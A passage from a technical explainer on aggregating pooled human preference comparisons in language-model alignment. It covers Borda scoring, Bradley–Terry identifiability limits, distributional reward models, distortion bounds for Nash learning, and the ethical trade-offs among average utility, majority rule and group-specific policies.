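where u_i(y) is the utility of y for person i, and F_i(x) is the share of responses with a utility below x for that person, counting ties as half. Borda therefore converts each utility into a percentile within that person's own ranking before averaging. Average utility skips the conversion.

Percentiles don't measure how much a person cares. If every difference between responses mattered ten times as much to someone, their percentiles would stay the same. Percentiles also compress extreme values. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, a response that moves from the mean to one standard deviation above it gains 34 percentile points, while one that moves from two standard deviations above the mean to three gains only 2. Borda therefore gives too little weight to people with a lot at stake, like the low-income students.

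The conversion is sometimes harmless. If each person's utilities are spread evenly over a range, the percentile is the utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Borda picks the response with the highest average rescaled utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, apart from some unusual distributions, Borda ranks responses by average utility if individual deviations from each response's average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. P(y ≻ y') then depends only on the difference between the two responses' average utilities, so strong stochastic transitivity holds and the other scores give the same ranking. The grant example breaks this condition because people differ far more about the grant than about ordinary content.

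### Why comparisons can't reveal average utility

When one person judges the same pair many times, their choices reveal how much they care, since people choose more consistently when the stakes are high. If that person follows the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of their choices equal the difference in utility between the two options. But pooling judgments from different people loses this information.

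Consider two responses, y and y', and three populations in which everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model:

| Population | How often people choose y | P(y ≻ y') | Average utility of y minus that of y' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Everyone: 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Some strongly favour y | A quarter: 98%; the rest: 34% | 50% | +0.48 |
| Some strongly favour y' | A quarter: 2%; the rest: 66% | 50% | −0.48 |

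In the second population, a quarter of people prefer y by a utility gap of 3.89, and the rest prefer y' by a gap of 0.66. The pooled judgments are identical in all three populations, although the better response differs.

No choice of Ψ can fix this, because Ψ is applied to the preference probability after pooling. That probability is 50% in both populations, so Ψ gives the same value for both. The logit undoes the logistic curve for one person, but the logit of several people's average probability need not equal the average of their log-odds. In the second population, the average of the individual log-odds is 0.48, while the log-odds of the pooled judgments are 0. The same objection applies to maximal lotteries and to any other rule that starts from pooled preference probabilities.

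Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem arises for every nonlinear link function. With a linear link, each person would choose y with probability 1/2 plus a constant times their utility gap. The pooled probability would then be 1/2 plus the same constant times the average gap, so one could recover the average gap from the pooled data, and mean win probability would rank responses by average utility. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps, so the problem is worst when some people have strong preferences.

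The same loss can occur when people don't disagree at all. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat prompts as the voters and a model's strategies for answering them as the candidates. Suppose a model can't tell three kinds of prompt apart and must use one strategy for all of them. With numbers filled in, one of their examples looks like this:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility |
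|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The careful strategy is not the best on any prompt, so both Borda and Copeland prefer the direct one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why preference training can suppress habits such as backtracking, which helps on hard problems but looks clumsy on easy ones. They proved that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best achievable utility can exceed a trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

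### Reward models that predict disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues responded with distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each response instead of one number. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another outputs probabilities for a fixed set of values. Both train on ordinary comparisons.

They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward model's input did not include which instruction each annotator had followed. The mean-and-variance model attributed 47% of the variation in utility to hidden context on the combined data, compared with 11% on the helpfulness data alone and 23% on the harmlessness data.

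They then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response to a safe one on 25% of these prompts. The fixed-values version did so on 32% when it ranked responses by their mean, but on only 13% when it ranked them by the 1st percentile of their distributions, which penalizes responses that divide opinion. It judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the standard model. This early result is encouraging, but the researchers tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot on the new rewards.

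The fitted distributions also aren't a reliable estimate of the true spread of utilities, because the training loss treats the utilities of two responses as independent draws even though the same person judges both. Suppose half of people value A at 10 and B at 9, and the other half value A at 1 and B at 0. Everyone prefers A, but with independent draws from the true distributions, B would win a quarter of the time.

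*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, a later paper, represents disagreement with a small set of reward functions, fitted so that the share scoring y above y' matches the share of annotators who prefer y. The method needs neither annotators' identities nor predefined groups. It preserves disagreement that a single reward would erase, but it can't recover stakes, because the three populations above would give it the same data. The variance-aware reward model described earlier adds yes-or-no labels to the comparisons for this reason.

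### How much utility can be lost

Even when the best response can't be identified, we can still ask how bad the chosen one might be. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this with distortion, a concept from social choice theory. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

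In the paper's model, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses y over y' with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(y'))). The parameter η, written β in the paper, measures how reliably choices follow utility. If people pick a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 in 1% of judgments, η is log 99, or about 4.6.

With no penalty for leaving the reference policy, Nash learning, which trains the policy to hold its own against any opponent, has a distortion of

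(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The proof is short. The logistic curve is steepest where the utility gap is zero, with a slope of η/4, and it rises by only s = σ(η) − 1/2 as the gap grows from 0 to 1. If U is average utility, these two facts give

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · U(y) − s · U(y').

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality still holds after averaging over people and responses. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy, including the best policy, meaning the one with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is therefore at least zero when y comes from the Nash policy and y' from the best policy, so U(best)/U(Nash) is at most η/(4s), which equals the formula.

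Without a penalty, Bradley–Terry training chooses the Borda winner. That response is only guaranteed to win half its comparisons with an average opponent. The proof therefore has to use the average opponent as an intermediate step, which incurs a factor of order η twice and gives an upper bound on distortion of order η². Gölz and colleagues show that the true distortion is at least of order η.

| η | Chance of choosing utility 0 over utility 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry training |
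|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The same inequality gives a bound for Copeland. If there are no ties, a Copeland winner either beats the best response by majority or beats another response that beats the best one. In the first case it has the Nash guarantee, and in the second it has the same upper bound as Borda.

No method can improve on Nash learning's guarantee if each person judges only one pair. Suppose η = 4.6 and one response in a long list is special. For 19% of people, the special response has utility 1 and the others 0. For the remaining 81%, it has utility 0 and the others 0.1. Judgments on every pair then split evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, a ratio of 2.3, but nothing in the judgments shows which response is special, so with a long list any method will nearly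 always choose one of the others.

### The reference policy and the opponents

A penalty or limit on how far the policy moves from the reference policy can make Bradley–Terry training much worse. In a construction by Gölz and colleagues, judges compare a and b almost entirely with a third response, c, which the reference policy almost never gives. Suppose η = 4.6. For 96% of people, c has utility 1, a has 0.22 and b has 0. For the other 4%, b has utility 1, and a and c have 0. Response b wins 4.9% of its comparisons with c and a wins 4.6%, so b gets the higher reward. The limit prevents the trained policy from giving c often, so it mostly gives b, which has an average utility of 0.04. It could have given a, which has an average utility of 0.21.

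The ratio here is about 5, but similar examples with η = 10 give about 500, and the ratio generally grows exponentially with η. If developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of independently, the distortion has no upper limit. The guarantee for Nash learning holds in every case, measured against the best policy that stays as close to the reference.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the opponent distribution μ and the reference policy. They analysed a version of Bradley–Terry training that limits the size of the fitted rewards before training the policy. In a representative range of penalty strengths, its distortion is roughly proportional to ηB, where B bounds how far the log-probabilities under μ and the reference policy can differ. If μ matches the reference policy,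 the distortion is of order η, as it is for Nash learning. In the example with a, b and c, matching them would mean comparing a mostly with b, and a wins 70% of those judgments. The result is a good reason to collect comparisons between the reference model's own outputs, and it makes the welfare case for Nash learning much weaker than it first appeared.

### What a worst-case bound leaves out

A distortion of 2.34 means that a model can lose more than half the available utility, but populations where this happens, like the one with the special response, may be rare. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated comparisons that always followed the ratings, which makes η infinite, so the theoretical guarantee no longer limits the loss. Even so, among six groups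 defined by features such as age and coffee expertise, a policy designed for the worst-served group would have given it only 1.28 times the utility it got from Nash learning.

Nash learning raised average utility across the whole population but lowered it for several groups, compared with serving all four coffees equally often. Serving the coffees equally often had a worst-group ratio of only 1.12.

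The ratio also depends on what counts as zero. In the example with the special response, average utilities of 0.19 and 0.08 differ by a factor of 2.3. If every response were worth one extra unit to everyone, the averages would become 1.19 and 1.08, and the ratio would fall to 1.10, although the same choice would still leave people worse off by the same amount. The model also assumes one η for everybody, so a careless judge with strong feelings would look the same as a careful judge with weak ones.

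### Acceptability, majorities and stakes

Average utility isn't the only reasonable aim. Each way of scoring has a moral case behind it, and the cases conflict.

Borda rewards broad acceptability. A single model has to serve everyone, and a response that most people rank near the top may be a better default than one that a narrow majority loves and everyone else ranks last. Borda also uses more of each person's ranking than a count of majority wins does, without letting anyone claim to care more than others. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones, and that a response everyone ranks second may still be much worse than the favourite. Borda also doesn't always select the compromise, as Zhao and colleagues' example shows, where the careful strategy was a real compromise but didn't win under Borda.

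Judges can also benefit from misreporting their preferences under Borda. In the earlier case with A, B and C, the 60% who like A best could pretend to rank B last. B's score would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and A would win.

Majority rule, in the form of Copeland or maximal lotteries, has a simpler justification. If most people prefer y to y', it is hard to explain to them why the model gives y'. Everyone's vote counts equally on each pair, and adding weak alternatives doesn't change a Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries also have the best possible distortion, so a developer who cares about average utility but has only pooled comparisons has a reason to use them too. The Pell Grant example is an objection to majority rule, because low-income students would lose that vote however much the information mattered to them. They might also lose on many other prompts, since each prompt is a separate vote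 and they can't concede one prompt to win another.

People who want to maximize average utility say this is what goes wrong when a rule ignores stakes. They argue that if people didn't know which user they would be, they would accept a small chance of seeing irrelevant information in return for a chance of learning how to pay for college. On this view, the number of people on each side matters only because of how much each person benefits. But adding up benefits requires a common unit for different people's utilities, which comparisons don't provide. People could also exaggerate if stronger claims got more weight, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

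An average also ignores how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a more egalitarian measure such as Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, is higher for the equal outcome.

People's stakes in matters such as tone or length probably don't differ enough for these disagreements to be important. Their stakes in questions about money or health may differ enormously. The case for average utility seems strongest for those questions, but pooled comparisons are also least able to deliver it there.

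### What richer data adds

Collecting more judgments from each person can reveal differences that pooling hides, as long as the dataset records who made each one. Suppose each person in the three populations with identical preference probabilities judges the pair repeatedly, with independent errors. Two judgments each would separate the indifferent population from the two divided ones, because people in the divided populations would make the same choice twice 65% of the time, compared with 50% in the indifferent population. It would take three judgments each to show which side has the stronger feelings. In the population where some people strongly favour y, 26% of people would choose y all three times and 22% would choose y' all three times. The figures would be reversed in the other divided population.

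Real annotators would remember their earlier answers, so it is more practical to ask each person about different pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe two recent results for this approach, both for models in which utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full mix of preference types in the population. A developer could then maximize average utility, Nash welfare or any other objective.

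Collecting more comparisons from each person helps only if the method takes account of how that person's answers relate to each other. Gölz and colleagues considered rules that give a response no more than an equal share of the probability if it loses to every other response by majority. They proved that their lower bound still applies to any such rule, however many comparisons each person makes. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet this condition.

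Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also help. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, a recent analysis found that such choices, unlike pairwise ones, identify a population's utilities almost completely under suitable assumptions. Response times are another possible source of information, since a quick choice may indicate a strong preference. They are easy to record, but with long chatbot answers they would also depend on reading time.

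Developers who know something about a user may not need to give everyone the same answer. The college chatbot could ask about family income and mention the grant only to students who might qualify. Brodkey and colleagues' method uses one comparison per person to learn a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. It extends Nash learning's guarantee to every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the coffee study, the method reduced the worst-group ratio from 1.28 to 1.08.
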